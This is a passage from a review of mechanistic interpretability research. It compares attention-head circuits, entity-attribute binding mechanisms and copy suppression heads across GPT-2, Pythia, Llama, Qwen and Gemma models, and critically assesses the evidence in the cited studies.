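In the Qwen models, one or two heads seem to write the answer. Adding more of such a head's main output direction shifted the model between yes and no, often far enough to reverse its answer. In Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-1.7B, a single earlier head feeds both main heads. In Llama and Gemma, the strongest head instead appears to pass on an answer that earlier layers computed.

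Bhardia and colleagues also describe the Llama and Gemma circuits as more spread out. Their numbers support this for Gemma, but Llama's strongest head stands out more from its second-strongest than Qwen2.5-7B's does. They traced connections between heads only in Qwen, so the comparison with Llama rests mostly on when the answer becomes visible. A plot of two directions could miss an earlier signal in Qwen that lies along a third direction.

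Tokenization might explain the Llama result. Llama 3 splits 1923 into two tokens, "192" and "3", while Qwen splits it into four single digits and has to combine them. But Gemma also uses single digits and still shows the answer early, so tokenization can't explain the whole difference.

### Grouped-query attention as an explanation

Venkatesh argues that the design of the attention layers determines how concentrated a circuit is. On IOI, removing one head destroyed at least 80% of the logit difference in each of three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. The three Pythia models, which don't use it, took 2 to 5 removals. For copying a repeated sequence, the Qwen models took 2 to 6 removals, and the two Pythia models that could do the task took 22 to 28.

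But one removal in Qwen2.5-1.5B can disable six query heads, so six removals can disable up to 36, more than the 22 in Pythia-1.4B. The difference between the two models could come entirely from what counts as one removal.

The IOI results have further problems. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head is in the first layer, where a single ablation also destroyed the recall of facts, so the damage may have little to do with names. Venkatesh's Pythia models had only a weak preference for the right name, with logit differences of 0.29 to 0.55, whereas Xu measured 4.00 in Pythia 1B.

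The explanation also does not fit the number comparison results. Llama 3 and Gemma 2 also use grouped-query attention, and Gemma had the least concentrated circuit of the six models. Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, and that isolating the effect of grouped-query attention would require matched models trained with and without it.

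### Whether different components mean a different algorithm

Xu, like Bhardia and colleagues, infers different mechanisms largely from differences in which heads matter. Experiments inside single models show that this inference is risky.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia models a longer version of the copying prompts used to test induction heads, with ten unrelated words before the repetition. They varied only how common the words were in the training data. They extracted 75 circuits by automatically removing every connection that barely affected the output.

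In Pythia-1.4B, most of the variation between circuits from different frequency bands came from the extraction itself. Two circuits from different bands had 36.6% of their combined connections in common, while two from the same band had only 38.5% in common. Connections found for just one band improved performance on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on that band. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most bands were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

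To check that the tests could detect a difference, Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to follow one of two unrelated rules depending on a cue. The tests detected two computations in these models.

Copying may be an unusually uniform task, though. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tested whether circuits transfer between variants of a task in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For copying, they transferred in both directions for all nine pairs of variants. For IOI, where variants included adding a third person to the sentence, they transferred in both directions for only 3 of 21 pairs, in one direction for 14, and in neither for 4. Different circuits can therefore implement the same mechanism, as in copying, or different mechanisms, as in IOI, and only a transfer test distinguishes these cases.

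Such a test can't be run between families, because the connections of a Llama circuit don't exist in Qwen. The closest substitute is to check each step of the algorithm separately in each model, as Tigges and colleagues did in Pythia. Xu's screens test groups of heads but not the connections between them.

Conversely, it is also unsafe to infer that models with the same component use the same algorithm. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate IOI circuit for every prompt, starting from heads that affect the answer and identifying which earlier outputs caused each head to attend where it did. GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two groups according to the order of the names, while Pythia-160M's fell into smaller groups according to the wording of the sentence.

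Head 9 of layer 9, a name mover, appears in both of GPT-2's groups but receives different information in each. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item of a pair, and the name mover uses that mark. When the indirect object comes first, the name mover uses more general cues about parallel structure. These details are tentative, because a language model wrote the descriptions and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small passed a test of whether their descriptions fit. Still, if a study used one order of names in GPT-2 and the other in Llama, researchers could mistake a difference between prompts for a difference between families.

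Overlap between circuits is hard to interpret as well. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models. Components were consistent within a task. With the more common of two discovery methods, a median of 88.6% of each prompt's circuit belonged to the circuit for the whole task. But under that method, the circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, while the circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23. Ablating another task's circuit also damaged performance nearly as much as ablating the task's own. Much of these circuits evidently consists of components, mostly MLPs, that the model needs for almost any task.

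This casts some doubt on a second result of Merullo and colleagues, who found that IOI and a task about the colours of objects share 78% of their most important heads in GPT-2 Medium. Their stronger evidence comes from an intervention in which they adjusted four heads in the colour task to act as they do in IOI. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, which would be unexpected if the two tasks shared only general-purpose machinery.

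### Attribution graphs from Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) described circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku with attribution graphs. To draw one, researchers replace the model's MLPs with a trained substitute whose features are easier to interpret, then trace which features influenced which on a single prompt. In the best-known example, Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph leads from Dallas through Texas to Austin. Haiku's weights are not public, so outside researchers can look for the same steps only in open models.

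Franco and colleagues traced this prompt in Gemma 2 2B without a substitute model. The MLP in layer 17 adds information at the last position that makes head 5 of layer 18 retrieve a geographic association. The head attends to "Dallas" and brings "Austin" to the last position, where two MLPs and a later head reinforce it.

Franco and colleagues' account of Gemma has no separate Texas step. Gemma may go straight from Dallas to Austin, but the method does not trace what causes an MLP's output, so it could miss a Texas step inside the MLPs. They reproduced the retrieval of "Austin" from the position of "Dallas" on one prompt, but did not confirm the two-step reasoning that made the Haiku example notable.

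A graph for one prompt may also be a poor guide to other prompts. Li and Subramani built circuits from such features in Gemma 2 2B, using a related kind of substitute. The circuits were specific to their task, but few features recurred across examples.

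## How models track which attribute belongs to which entity

To complete an IOI prompt, a model only has to detect which name occurs twice, but most texts about two people require more. Suppose a text states that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To work out which city Bob lives in, a model has to represent that Bob goes with Thailand, not just that the text contains Alice, Bob, France and Thailand. This is the binding problem, which psychologists also study in vision, where people can see a green square and a blue circle without mixing up the colours. The pairing of Bob with Thailand exists only in this prompt, so the model can't have stored it in its weights during training and must represent it in its activations.

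### Binding IDs in LLaMA and Pythia

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a model puts matching tags, which they call binding IDs, on the two members of a pair. In their terms Bob is an entity and Thailand is his attribute. If k numbers the pairs in a prompt from 0, the activations at an attribute a and an entity e are

Z(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k) and Z(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k).

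The f terms depend only on the word, and the b terms depend only on the pair. To answer a question about Bob, the model selects the attribute whose tag matches Bob's. Feng and Steinhardt tested three predictions of this account, mainly in LLaMA-30B, a model from Meta's first Llama generation.

One prediction, factorizability, is that everything the model uses about an attribute is stored at that attribute's own position. To test this, researchers ran the model on a second prompt with other people and countries and saved the activations of its first country in every layer. They then replaced the activations of "France" with the saved ones, holding the rest of the context's activations fixed. When asked about Alice, the model now gave the new country's capital, while its answers about Bob stayed the same.

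Another prediction is position independence, meaning that the model's answers should not depend on where the stored vectors appear to be. In models with rotary positions, a researcher can change a vector's apparent position without changing the vector itself. Feng and Steinhardt gradually swapped the positions of the activations for Alice and Bob, and the answers hardly changed. When they did the same with the countries, the model increasingly favored the country that now came later, regardless of which person the question was about. They treated this as a bias and corrected their accuracy figures by subtracting each attribute's median score. This experiment would not work in GPT-2, which has no rotary positions.

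The formula's plus sign represents the prediction that an attribute's activation is the sum of a vector for the country and a vector for the tag. Subtracting the first attribute's average activation over 500 samples from the second's leaves b_A(1) − b_A(0), because the countries average out. Adding this difference to the first attribute's activation and subtracting it from the second's swaps their tags without changing the countries. The table shows how often LLaMA-30B then answered according to the original text.

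| Tags exchanged | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Those of the attributes | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Those of the entities | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Those of the attributes, using a random vector of equal length | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Scores near zero mean the model consistently gave the other person's city. If the edit had only damaged the model, it would have scored around 0.5. Recovery after a double exchange is even stronger evidence, because it shows that the model depends on whether the tags match rather than on which tag a word carries.

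The tags also work outside the task they come from. With three pairs in the prompt, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags with differences measured on several kinds of text. Differences from the same task gave an accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.87 from sentences that list both people before both countries, 0.80 from sentences about favourite foods, and 0.71 from coloured shapes. Short biographies, in which each attribute runs over many tokens, gave only 0.47. Random vectors gave 0.31, close to the chance level of 0.33.

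Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model of the Pythia and LLaMA families, and swapping the IDs had a more reliable effect in larger models. Part of this increase may occur because larger models are better at the task, since a swap can't reverse answers that a small model already gets wrong. Feng and Steinhardt suggest that the two unrelated families might be converging on one representation as their models get larger, although the families' training data overlap.

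Feng and Steinhardt also found an exception to the binding-ID account. In a multiple-choice task, the model had to label a film review, and the options came before the question, for instance "C: Negative" followed by "A: Positive". They copied in activations from another prompt, where "Negative" had the label A, replacing those at the last token of "Negative" and the following space. Under the binding-ID account, this should change nothing, because the word and its position in the list are the same in both prompts. But the model almost always switched labels. The activations at "Negative" evidently contained the label itself, which they call direct binding. LLaMA-30B could not do this task, so they used Tulu-13B, an instruction-tuned LLaMA. The exception could therefore come from the task or from the fine-tuning.

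### Counting pairs instead of tokens

*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) examined what kind of tag b(k) is. Dai and colleagues used prompts that put seven objects in seven boxes, beginning for instance with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H, and ending with "Box Z contains the". They collected the activations of the box's letter in this final query and looked for the directions in which those activations varied most. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, the main direction put the boxes in the order in which the text had introduced them. They call a box's place in this order its ordering ID.

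They then moved the activation of "Z" along this direction in equal steps. In one prompt, one step changed the answer from "coffee" to "stone", two or three steps changed it to "map", four changed it to the fifth object, and so on to the end of the list. The repeats and omissions suggest that each rank occupies a range on a continuous scale, so a fixed step sometimes stays within a range and sometimes skips one.

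A tag for order is compatible with position independence, because the order of the pairs and the position of a token are different quantities. Putting "I will find out that" in front of the list moves every box five tokens to the right, but Box M is still in the second pair. Dai and colleagues found that the value on the ordering direction had a high rank correlation with order and almost none with the length of such filler. In a stricter test, they inserted a run of interjections ("ah, ah") after the first pair, long enough to occupy all the positions where the other pairs had been. One step along the direction still led the model to the second object, whereas it should have led to an "ah" if the direction encoded token position.

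Feng and Steinhardt's position test is also consistent with this account. They changed the apparent position of vectors that the model had already computed. By then the vectors encoded which pair they belonged to, such as "second pair", and changing their apparent position did not change that information.

The ordering ID does not itself record that two things belong together. Dai and colleagues rewrote the prompts so that the objects and boxes appeared in the same passage but were not related ("I see apple, somewhere else there is Box E"). The ordering values of an object and the box of the same rank were still strongly correlated, only slightly less than with the original prompts. The model seems to number items in order whether or not they are related, and in a simple list, items that belong together happen to get the same number.

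Dai and colleagues saw the same pattern in Llama 3 8B, Qwen1.5-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Float-7B, a fine-tuned Llama. The layer and step size differed between models, so the replication applies to the shape of the effect and not its strength. It also covers only part of the original mechanism, because Dai and colleagues edited the entity in the query, whereas Feng and Steinhardt edited entities and attributes in the context. The study can't show how the model numbers the pairs.

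### Twenty pairs

Both studies used short lists. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) used longer ones, with up to 20 groups of two or three entities. They tested nine instruction-tuned models with 2 to 72 billion parameters: three from Gemma 2, four from Qwen2.5 and two from Llama 3.1. They wrote ten tasks, ran two of them on all nine models, and ran all ten on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B.

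Their main experiment separates three ways a model could find an answer. In the original prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In a second prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers saved the residual stream at the last token of the second prompt, in the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. They then inserted it at the same token position and layer while the model ran on the original prompt, and read the new answer.

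| Mechanism | What the inserted vector would carry | Answer in the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "the second group" | jam |
| Lexical | "the group containing Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to the word "pie" | pie |
| None of these | nothing that affects retrieval | tea |

The positional mechanism retrieves by ordering ID. The lexical mechanism looks for "Ann" and reports what goes with her. The reflexive mechanism is useful for questions such as "Who loves tea?", where the answer, "Tim", comes before "tea" in the text. The activations at "Tim" can't contain anything about a later word, so a search for a position marked "tea" would not find him. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, the model copies a pointer to "Tim" forward to the position of "tea". The word "tea" in the question retrieves this pointer, and the last token uses it to attend back to "Tim".

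To test whether the inserted vector already contained the answer, they changed the answer in the second prompt to "cod", a word that was not in the original prompt. Inserting the vector no longer produced the second prompt's answer, but inserting the vector from one layer later made the model answer "cod". So the earlier layer's vector held something that works only if the model can find the word in the original prompt.

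With 20 groups, positional retrieval controlled Gemma 2 2B's answers when the inserted rank was at the beginning or end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of them when it was in the middle. Many of the other answers came from groups near the inserted rank, which suggests that the positional signal was blurred rather than missing. Where positional retrieval was weak, the model also relied on the lexical and reflexive mechanisms. The lexical mechanism dominated when the question asked for the last item of a group, the reflexive mechanism dominated when it asked for the first, and both contributed when it asked for the middle item. The same pattern appeared in all three model families.

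The blur is roughly what one would expect from the earlier findings. Feng and Steinhardt found that a model confuses two pairs whose tags are close together. If the ordering values lie along a short scale, 20 of them will be crowded, and those in the middle have neighbours on both sides. The linear probe results were consistent with this. The probes easily distinguished the first and last groups, while the middle groups overlapped more as the list grew. Adding filler sentences to make the short lists as long as the long ones made little difference, so the number of groups matters more than the number of tokens.

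Gur-Arieh and colleagues then combined the mechanisms in one formula. If the inserted vector points to group p by position, to group l by name and to group r by reflexive pointer, the score of group i is

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ(p)²) + w_lex(l) · [i = l] + w_ref(r) · [i = r].

N is a bell curve centered on p, with a width σ that depends on p, and each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. They fitted the weights to thousands of averaged answers, then compared the formula's probabilities with the model's on combinations left out of the fitting. They measured agreement as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so identical distributions score 1. The ranges below cover questions about the first, middle and last item of a group in one task.

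| Version of the formula | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.94–0.96 | 0.92–0.94 |
| Positional only, as a bell curve | 0.69–0.84 | 0.78–0.86 |
| Positional only, all probability on one group | 0.42–0.46 | 0.53–0.56 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44–0.57 | 0.54–0.58 |

The often-quoted 95% is the average similarity between two probability distributions for Gemma 2 2B, not the share of answers the formula predicts. The comparison with what the study calls the prevailing view, which averages 0.44, is also a bit unfair, because a positional signal does much better when it is allowed to spread to neighbouring groups. The lexical and reflexive terms still add a good deal, but less in Qwen than in Gemma, so the two families appear to use the same mechanisms in different proportions. Within the Qwen family, the positional mechanism grew stronger with model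 size.

In an ordinary prompt, all three mechanisms point to the same answer, so the model may need only one of them most of the time. The experiment measures which mechanism determines the model's answer when they conflict. When the researchers made two mechanisms agree, the model consistently chose the group they pointed to.

### Lookbacks and changed bindings

Nikhil Prakash and colleagues gave the most influential account of how a tag at the end of the prompt leads the model back to the right word. In 2024 they traced a circuit of attention heads for the box task and found that fine-tuning strengthens a positional mechanism that the base model already has. In 2025 they described a more general pattern, the lookback, in Llama 3 70B. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) summarises it with a story in which Bob fills a jar with beer and Carla fills a cup with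 coffee. The model gives ordering IDs to the character, the object and the contents. A question about Bob and the jar supplies two of these IDs, which together form a pointer. The pointer matches an address at an earlier token, and the model attends to that token and retrieves the contents.

If this is right, the match should be visible in the query and key vectors of particular heads. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues looked for it in Llama 3.1 8B, using prompts with nine objects in nine boxes (*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, 2026). For each head, they averaged the products of the last token's query with the keys of boxes whose rank matched the question, then subtracted the same average for boxes whose rank did not match. The difference is the part of the interaction due to order, and it took up only two or three dimensions. A similar comparison for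 the object's identity gave a separate lexical part of nine or ten dimensions.

Lee and colleagues then swapped these coordinates between the keys of two boxes. Swapping either the order part or the lexical part moved some of the head's attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect. These results confirm two of the three mechanisms with a very different method from Gur-Arieh and colleagues' patching, and show that a single head can use both.

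Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied what happens when a binding changes. In their example, Box R contains the rabbit, Box S the sock and Box T the toy, and an instruction then swaps the items of Box S and Box R. Patching in Gemma 2 9B suggested that the model applies the swap only when asked about a box, rather than rewriting its record of all the boxes as soon as it reads the instruction. Information about the sock reached the answer directly from the sentence where it first appeared, while information about the boxes passed through the swap instruction and the question.

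They searched for the heads responsible in two Gemma and two Llama models, using the five roles in Prakash and colleagues' circuit as a guide. In Gemma 2 9B, a circuit of 38 of the 672 heads reached an accuracy of 0.89, compared with 1.00 for the whole model and 0.34 for random sets of heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit of 40 of the 1,024 heads reached 0.84. As with Seth and colleagues' circuits, these scores alone don't show that the roles recur. Copying attention patterns between prompts gives better evidence. In Gemma 2 9B, copying patterns into one group of heads raised the score of the object at the other address by 6.79, but raised the score of the other prompt's object by only 0.26. These heads determine which position the model attends to and don't carry the content. The same group had this role in Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, but not in Llama 3.2 3B.

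Oh and Demberg then changed the tags inside these heads, as Feng and Steinhardt had done in the residual stream. Either changing the tag in the query or exchanging the tags in the keys should shift attention to the other pair. Doing both should leave attention on the original pair. The figures are changes in the log ratio of attention to the other pair to attention to the original one.

| Model | Query changed | Keys changed | Both changed | Random direction |
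|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.66 | 2.08 | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.04 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.46 | 1.32 | 1.69 | −0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.98 | 0.17 |

Gemma 2 9B behaves as the matching account predicts, and changing the query makes the ratio about 14 times larger. In the Llama models, only the keys have much effect. Oh and Demberg conclude that the two families share the strategy but implement it differently.

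I would not treat this as strong evidence of a difference between families. Gemma 3 12B shows the predicted pattern only weakly, and its response to a changed query is barely larger than Llama 3.1 8B's. Lee and colleagues also found that the queries in Llama 3.1 8B fall into the same order-based clusters as the keys, so the query evidently contains the tag in at least some heads. But they exchanged only keys, so their interventions don't show whether the tag in the query matters. The two studies also used different tasks and different methods of selecting heads.

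### Tags for relations, neighbours and imagined worlds

In all these tasks an entity has one attribute, or at most two, but real descriptions involve several relations at once. A table may be manufactured in Australia and designed somewhere else, and a brush designed in France. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) uses passages of this kind and assigns each attribute two numbers, one for the rank of its entity and one for the rank of its relation. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B, a linear model with two to five components could predict both numbers from activations in the middle layers. The attributes form a rough grid when plotted on the two main components, with France in the cell for the second entity (the brush) and the second relation (design).

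Moving an attribute's activation across the grid raised its score when it entered the cell that the question called for and lowered it when it entered other cells. Disturbing activations within the grid's subspace destroyed accuracy, while disturbing a random subspace had little effect. Dai and colleagues used questions with an unusual form ("given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?") because a direct question would let the model find the answer by matching words, as an induction head does. The experiment therefore shows that the models can use the grid, but not how much they rely on it for normal questions.

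The grid also transfers less well between subjects than Feng and Steinhardt's tags seemed to. A reading rule learned on one subject, such as cities, often failed on another. It worked much better after the researchers shifted the activations by the average difference between the two subjects. But they calculated a separate shift for each cell, which supplies part of the information the rule is supposed to recover. The two findings may be compatible, because Feng and Steinhardt transferred differences between tags, and a constant shift between subjects would leave those differences unchanged.

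A token can also carry information about more than one entity. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters, each with one of 15 traits, and trained probes that could learn several separate codes for the same trait. The two most prominent codes represented the trait of the character being described and the trait of the character just before. The probe weights for the two were nearly uncorrelated (0.11), so the model encodes "this character is patient" and "the last character was patient" in different directions.

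The model uses the two codes for different purposes. The code for the previous character helps it answer who came after whom, or whether neighbouring characters conflict. The model doesn't use this code to answer whether anyone in the story is tall, even though a probe can read the answer from it. Researchers relying on probing alone would have counted it as a second store of bindings.

Bogdan and Lindsey connect this limit with an example in which one word has two bindings: "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares, and Alice consumes drinks." Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o struggled to say what Bob prepares, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could answer. These two newer models may bind entities in a way the open models do not, but their weights are closed, so outside researchers can't check.

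Steele and colleagues found something like binding tags for whole contexts. In their prompts, a cup is blue in reality but green in a painting, a dream or someone's belief. They trained a subspace of at most four dimensions so that replacing its contents switched the model from one colour to the other. A subspace trained on one kind of context also worked on the others, well above random subspaces, in Qwen2.5-3B, Pythia-2.8B and Falcon3-3B, a model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. This transfer is more informative than the switch itself, which the subspace was trained to produce. The comparison between families is less exact because the intervention came two layers before the end in Qwen and a little past the middle in the other two.

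### Replicated, narrowed or replaced

Feng and Steinhardt claimed that models mark entity-attribute pairs with an abstract tag, and that changing the tag changes the answer. This has held up in every family where researchers tested it: Llama from its first generation to 3.1, Pythia, Qwen and Gemma. Some tests edited the context, others the query or the last token, and others the keys of single heads. Because they did not copy the original test, their agreement is more convincing evidence for the general idea but less convincing for the exact formula, which has its most direct support in LLaMA-30B.

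Experiments with longer lists contradicted the claim that an attribute's activations contain nothing relevant except the word and its tag. Lexical retrieval requires the activations at "ale" to contain some information about Ann, which the original account rules out. The first experiments missed this because, with two pairs, the ordering signal is strong enough to override everything else. When Feng and Steinhardt exchanged the tags of France and Thailand, any information about Alice at "France" stayed where it was, but LLaMA-30B still followed the tags nearly every time.

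These findings therefore narrow the positional account rather than replace it. Without its positional term, the score of Gur-Arieh and colleagues' formula drops from about 0.95 to 0.67 in Gemma 2 2B, so the positional tag remains essential even in lists of 20. Direct binding now seems closer to the rule than to an oddity of one multiple-choice task, since lexical and reflexive retrieval also depend on one member of a pair carrying information about the other. The resemblance is not exact, because a reflexive pointer works only if the model can attend to the word it points to, whereas in Tulu-13B the activations at the option were enough to determine the label.

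## Copy suppression heads

Single attention heads do most of the copy suppression in a model, whereas binding involves many components in every model. Researchers have described one of these heads, head 7 of layer 10 in GPT-2 small (L10H7), in unusual detail. Wang and colleagues had already found it in the IOI circuit, as one of the negative name movers that lower the score of the correct name. *Copy Suppression* explained this behaviour by examining what the head does on ordinary text.

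### How L10H7 works

The expected next word after "All's fair in love and" is "war". GPT-2 small gets there partly through these steps:

1. Components in earlier layers predict "love", a word that is already in the text.
2. At "and", L10H7's query reflects this prediction, so the head attends back to "love".
3. The head writes a vector that lowers the score of "love".

In *All's Fair in Love and Love*, a blog post about the work, McDougall, Conmy and Rushing report that the model continues with "love and love" when they ablate L10H7. L11H10 does the same job to a lesser extent.

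Both are negative heads, which mainly reduce the model's confidence in particular tokens. On IOI prompts, the name movers predict "Mary", and the negative heads respond by attending to "Mary" and lowering its score. To confirm the connection, the researchers replaced what the name movers send to the negative heads with activations from prompts about unrelated names. The negative heads then attended almost equally to "Mary" and "John". They evidently follow a general rule that happens to reduce performance on this task.

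### What the figures measure

The researchers first sampled cases from the 5% of tokens in a large body of web text where L10H7 had its greatest effect. In 80% of these cases, all three steps occurred: a word from the text was among the model's top ten predictions before the head acted, the head gave that word its highest or second-highest attention, and the word was among the ten whose scores the head lowered most.

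They then tested the head's weights over the whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Let u(t) be the output vector of token t, and m(s) the output of the first MLP for token s, which works better than the raw embedding as GPT-2 small's representation of an input token. If the head attends only to s, then apart from normalisation it changes the score of t by

V(t, s) = u(t)ᵀ W_OV m(s),

where W_OV is the head's output-value matrix. For 84.70% of tokens s, the ten tokens whose scores fall most include s itself. On real text, the corresponding figure was 78.24% of the cases where the head's attention to a token exceeded 10%. Often the token that falls most is a close relative of the attended one, such as "prison" when the head attends to "prisons".

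The other weight test concerns attention. With W_QK as the head's query-key matrix, the match between a prediction of t and an earlier token s is

Q(t, s) = u(t)ᵀ W_QK m(s).

For 95.72% of tokens t, the best match in the entire vocabulary is t itself.

Because GPT-2 small has tied embeddings, a head that only looks for earlier copies of the current token could also pass this test. That explanation fails for L10H7, whose match became much weaker when a control replaced u(t) with m(t). A duplicate token head in layer 3, which does look for copies, showed the opposite pattern.

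The best-known figure, 76.9%, comes from an ablation that tries to remove everything the head does except copy suppression. At each position, it keeps the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the logit lens ranks as the likeliest next tokens. From each of those, it keeps only the part that lowers the same token's score. The share of the effect that survives is

1 − D(kept) / D(removed).

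D(kept) is the average distance (KL divergence) between the model's normal predictions and its predictions under this ablation. D(removed) is the same distance when the researchers replace the head's whole direct effect with its average. The ablation keeps 82% of the head's net reduction in the model's loss, but only 45% of its effect on loss when changes on every token are counted by size, regardless of direction.

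Under the same ablations, many other heads in the last three layers kept more than half of their effect, although none matched L10H7's 76.9%. The ablation also leaves the head's real attention weights in place for the tokens it keeps, so it does not test whether the theory can predict those weights. In a stricter version, the researchers recalculated the attention using only the part of the query that points along the predicted token's output vector. This preserved 25% of the effect, or 61% once they allowed for related words and fitted a scale and an offset for every token. The researchers don't know what else in the query matters, which *All's Fair in Love and Love* gives as the main limitation of the work.

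### GPT-2 Medium and Pythia

The researchers ran the query-key test on every head of GPT-2 Medium. Two heads stood out, and both were among the three most negative heads on IOI. This agreement is good evidence because the query-key test uses the weights and covers the whole vocabulary, while the IOI measurement uses prompts about names. But GPT-2 Medium has the same developer, tokenizer and tied embeddings as GPT-2 small, so the result shows only that the mechanism recurs in a larger model of the same family. It is also unclear how this result fits with Merullo and colleagues' finding that the one active negative head in GPT-2 Medium helps the model choose the right name.

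The original evidence for other families is a correlation. Catherine Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that some large models contain what are now called anti-induction heads. After "river chair apple smoke. river chair apple", such a head lowers the score of "smoke", which an induction head would raise. *Copy Suppression* scored heads in several kinds of model, including Pythia, on anti-induction with repeated random tokens and on suppressing the right name in IOI. Among heads with positive scores on both, the two scores were strongly correlated, and L10H7 ranked first on each.

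The correlation shows that these heads do not specialise in names, but not that they work like L10H7. A head could also find the earlier "apple", attend to the next word, "smoke", and lower its score even if no earlier component had predicted it. The researchers acknowledged that they had no mechanistic account of copy suppression in larger models. The Pythia cases were also weaker than those in GPT-2. They still show that neither tied embeddings nor dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training) is necessary for such heads to form, because EleutherAI trained the Pythia models without either.

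*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* applied the copy-suppression-preserving ablation to Pythia. Tigges and colleagues counted a head as a copy suppression head if the ablation preserved more than 10% of its effect, a low bar compared with L10H7's 76.9%. These heads appeared in several sizes of Pythia after roughly as much training as the name movers did, but they formed at varying speeds and with varying strength.

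According to Tigges and colleagues, these heads help with IOI in Pythia because earlier layers already predict both names strongly, and the heads suppress the name that occurs more often, which is the wrong one. The same rule can therefore hurt performance in GPT-2 small and improve it in Pythia, depending on what earlier layers have predicted. Part of this difference may come from how Tigges and colleagues chose the heads, because their ablation criterion would have excluded a Pythia head that suppressed the right name.

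*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) offers similar evidence. The study gave GPT-2 small 10,000 prompts containing false statements, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model preferred the copied answer, "Google", to the true one, "Apple", in 96% of them. Some heads reduced this preference, mainly by attending to "Google" and lowering its score rather than by raising the score of "Apple". The paper reports similar results for Pythia-6.9B. Copy suppression would produce this pattern, but the study did not set out to test whether the heads attend to "Google" because earlier layers predict it.

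### Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 test copy suppression in newer families, and the closest ones mostly examine something adjacent.

The nearest result for Gemma comes from *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), which compared questions with negated versions that should make Gemma 3 12B abandon its original answer. Restoring the outputs of five selected heads to what they had been without the negation reversed 21.4% of the shift between the original answer and the alternative, compared with 2.1% for random heads from the same layers. For one of the five, restoring only what it took from the answer's own tokens raised the probability of the original answer by about 14%, so under negation this head reads an answer and lowers its probability. Five separately chosen heads in Gemma 3 4B had a combined effect of 29.5%, compared with 12.0% for random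 heads. Neither experiment shows that a prior prediction triggers the suppression.

The evidence for copying in Qwen and OLMo is stronger than the evidence for suppression. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) reports that silencing heads that favour a wrong answer copied from the prompt moved Pythia-1.4B, Qwen3-1.7B and several training checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B towards the correct answer by 0.7 to 2.0 nats (units of log-probability), but had almost no effect in Qwen3-8B. In OLMo 2 7B, the copying heads remained just as influential after the model had stopped giving the copied answer. Something must outweigh them, but not necessarily suppression, since heads that raise the correct answer contributed substantially in the models that rarely copied.

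All four families use rotary position embeddings, so a single matrix Q(t, s) no longer describes a head's attention. To repeat the original query-key test, researchers would have to calculate the matrix at several token distances. The ablation is easier to transfer because it uses the attention weights the model computes.

### Why such heads form

*Copy Suppression* offers three theories, which it calls speculative. They make different predictions about other families.

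One theory is that negative heads compensate for tied embeddings. In a tied model, the current token's embedding raises that token's own score as the next prediction, and negative heads could cancel this effect. If this were the whole explanation, the heads should form in GPT-2, Gemma and small Qwen models but not in Pythia, Mistral or the larger Llamas. However, they also form in Pythia. Tying may still make the heads stronger, since the strongest ones the researchers found were in GPT-2 small and in models that Stanford trained to the same design, all with tied embeddings.

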